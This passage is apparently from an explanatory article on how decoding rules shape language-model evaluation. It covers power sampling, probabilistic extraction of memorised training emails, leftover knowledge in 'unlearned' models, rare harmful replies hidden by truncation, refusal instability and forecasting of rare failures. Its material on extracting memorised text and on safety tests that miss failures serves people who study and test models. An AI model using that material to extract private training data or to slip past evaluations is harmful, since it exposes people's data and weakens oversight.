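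Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that the power distribution causes the gains. They examined several samplers, including *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster method that had matched or beaten Karan and Du's algorithm in 13 of 16 comparisons. None of the samplers closely approximated the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. A much simpler method did about as well. It generates 16 answers in parallel at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0% of MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

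Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4%, but the base version collapsed into very short answers. Longer answers tend to be less probable, and raising probabilities to the fourth power widens the gap. For example, 50 extra tokens with a probability of 0.9 each make an answer about 0.005 times as probable as the shorter one, and the fourth power reduces that ratio to less than a billionth. The samplers may therefore work partly because they don't match the power distribution exactly.

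The decoding rule's effect also depends on the test's scoring method. In *self-consistency*, a system samples several solutions and gives the most common final answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling reduced accuracy under this method in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose two solutions with a probability of 0.20 each lead to the right answer, one solution with a probability of 0.25 leads to a wrong answer, and the rest of the probability is spread thinly across many other answers. The right answer wins the vote by 40% to 25%. Power sampling with $\alpha=4$ raises the right answer's share to 45% and the wrong answer's to 55%, so the wrong answer wins.

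These results support a modest version of the masking claim. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 can badly understate how often a base model could solve a problem. Simple self-distillation, which used no outside solutions, provides similar evidence for code. The evidence that decoding alone can match reinforcement learning is much weaker.

### Greedy search misses memorised text

Researchers testing a model's stored knowledge usually want to know whether it can produce something at all. The standard test for memorised training text gives the model the start of a training document and checks whether greedy search continues it word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) used this test and found that beam search, keeping 100 candidate texts at once, uncovered only marginally more memorised text. But beam search, like greedy search, looks for a single high-probability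 text, so the comparison could not show what repeated sampling would find.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, measured that directly. They used 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, with 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. They did not need to generate thousands of responses. A single pass over the true text gives the probability of each of its tokens, and the product of these is the chance $p_z$ that one response reproduces the target exactly. The chance of at least one match in $n$ independent responses is then

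$$1-(1-p_z)^n$$

Greedy search reproduced 1.3% of the targets with the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 3.07% with the 12-billion-parameter model. Top-k sampling with $k=40$ reproduced at most 9.04% and 16.07%, however many attempts were made. In one case, greedy search matched the original for 36 tokens, then diverged because the original's next token ranked second, and never returned to the text. Top-k sampling had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

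With enough attempts, a model might produce a text by luck, so Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails the model had not seen. Even with a very large number of attempts, fewer than 1% of these had a 10% chance of appearing, compared with over 5% of the training emails. Later work also sets a minimum probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* describes 0.001 as a very conservative minimum under top-k sampling with k = 40. For a 50-token passage, this requires an average probability of about 87% per token, far above the one in twelve that GPT-2 Large gave to ordinary human text. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), measuring probabilities should produce fewer false negatives than greedy search.

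The choice of decoding rule can reverse a comparison between models. With greedy search, Pythia-1B appeared to have memorised more than GPT-Neo-1.3B, but repeated sampling gave the opposite order.

Greedy search can also overstate what users will encounter. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, a user needed more than 17 attempts before the share of passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing matched the rate under greedy search.

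### Has an "unlearned" model forgotten?

Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific material from a model, such as private data or a copyrighted book. A model can pass a test that uses greedy decoding if its top choice changes, even if the old answer is now its second choice.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy search suggested that the knowledge was gone, but sampling still produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%. An upper bound is not an estimate, though. If none of $n$ samples contains the answer, the 95% bound is

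$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

which is still just over 10% after 28 samples. A high bound can therefore mean that the model remembers or that the test was too short.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how often at least one of several responses reveals the forgotten fact. One test used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. They drew 200 plain samples per question from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and a second model checked whether each response implied the true answer. The table gives the share of questions with at least one such response.

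| Model | 1 response | 16 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 72% | 89% |
| Never trained on these authors | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 21% | 56% | 75% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 11% | 37% | 55% |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 5% | 29% | 60% |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

The model that never saw the invented authors can't have remembered anything about them, yet it gave the "forgotten" answer to 62% of the questions within 128 responses. Evidently, some answers are easy to guess or the automatic check is lenient. NPO clearly exceeds this control, as do two methods not shown here, GradDiff (84%) and NPO+ENT (76%), but BLUR-NPO and LoUK stay slightly below it. Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting is therefore too strong.

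A similar thing happened in a test on news articles. One question asked for the new number of bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. A model retrained without the article answered 669 in one of its 64 responses.

RULE, the researchers' own method, trains the model against the most revealing responses it generates. RULE's 4% is so far below the control that the model has probably learned to avoid the correct answers, which is different from never having known them.

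### Rare behaviours need many samples, and truncation can hide them completely

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some request in 1% of sampled responses. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100 independent samples is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

If a behaviour occurs in one of every hundred responses, a tester needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 3,000 if it occurs once in a thousand. Greedy search produces a single response, so repeating it a hundred times adds almost nothing.

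If top-p always cuts the token that the harmful reply has to begin with, no number of samples will reveal that reply. The TOFU tests came close to this case. With top-p at 0.2, the share of revealing answers stayed almost constant as the number of responses grew, even at a temperature of 1, because the extra responses were nearly copies of each other, as they would be with greedy search. A low temperature has a milder effect. If the reply depends on the model choosing a token with a probability of 0.01 over one with a probability of 0.99, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the reply's rate to about one in 10,000, so 100 samples have only a 1% chance of showing it.

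Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much sampling affects refusals. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full help) across the 20 responses. Sampling does not explain all of that variation. At a temperature of 1, 13% to 24% of requests received different verdicts across seeds, but 5% to 12% did so even with greedy search, because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the model that judged the responses. Verdicts varied most for requests for copyrighted text and least for requests about self-harm.

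Larsen recommends sampling one response for greedy search, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These samples are enough to find the verdict a model gives most often, but far too few to detect rare failures. If a model refuses a request 99 times in 100, its most common verdict is refusal, and three samples would reveal the exception only 3% of the time.

The number of requests matters as well as the number of samples per request. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, a test with 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a service that handles a million has a 63% chance of producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. For each request, they estimate the probability $p$ of the behaviour, even when no response has shown it, and convert it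 to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

They found that the highest score among $n$ requests grows roughly linearly with $\log n$. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger $n$. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such a forecast applies only to the decoding rule used to compute the probabilities. If the service truncates and the test did not, the forecast may be too high.

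A model's failures can depend on the decoding rule, which is one reason to test a deployed system under the rule it will use. If a company runs a model with greedy search and customers can't change that, they may never see a failure that appears only in untruncated samples. Testing only without truncation could also miss failures that the deployment rule causes, such as loops. But the deployment test is no longer valid once the settings change, and anyone who downloads an open model can change them.

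### Separating the model from the decoder

A tester who wants to know about both the model and the deployed system can use the same prompts for a series of measurements:

1. **Score fixed texts under the unaltered distribution.** Run the model over a known answer, a training passage or an example of the harmful reply, and multiply the token probabilities at a temperature of 1 without truncation. Do the same for comparable texts that the model can't have seen, or use a model that never had the material. The same pass shows which tokens a truncation rule would cut, as in the exclusion rate. A low score for one wording does not rule out the same content in other words.
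2. **Sample without truncation.** Draw enough responses at a temperature of 1 to detect the rate that matters, and check that the software adds no cutoff by default. This covers the wordings that the fixed texts missed.
3. **Sample under the deployment settings.** Keep the number of responses and the grading method the same, so that only the decoding rule differs.
4. **Report the settings and the counts.** Give the temperature, every cutoff and penalty, the order in which the software applies them, the length limit, the number of samples per prompt and the number that showed the behaviour. If none did, give the upper bound as well.

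Outside testers usually can't control the newest commercial models well enough to make all of these measurements, but they can still sample responses from the service as offered and report how many they drew.

Suppose a harmful reply appears in 12 of 1,000 plain samples and in none of 1,000 samples under the deployment settings. The model has the tendency, and the decoding rule suppresses it to a rate probably below 0.3%. If the provider later loosens the cutoff, the harmful reply could return without any change to the model.
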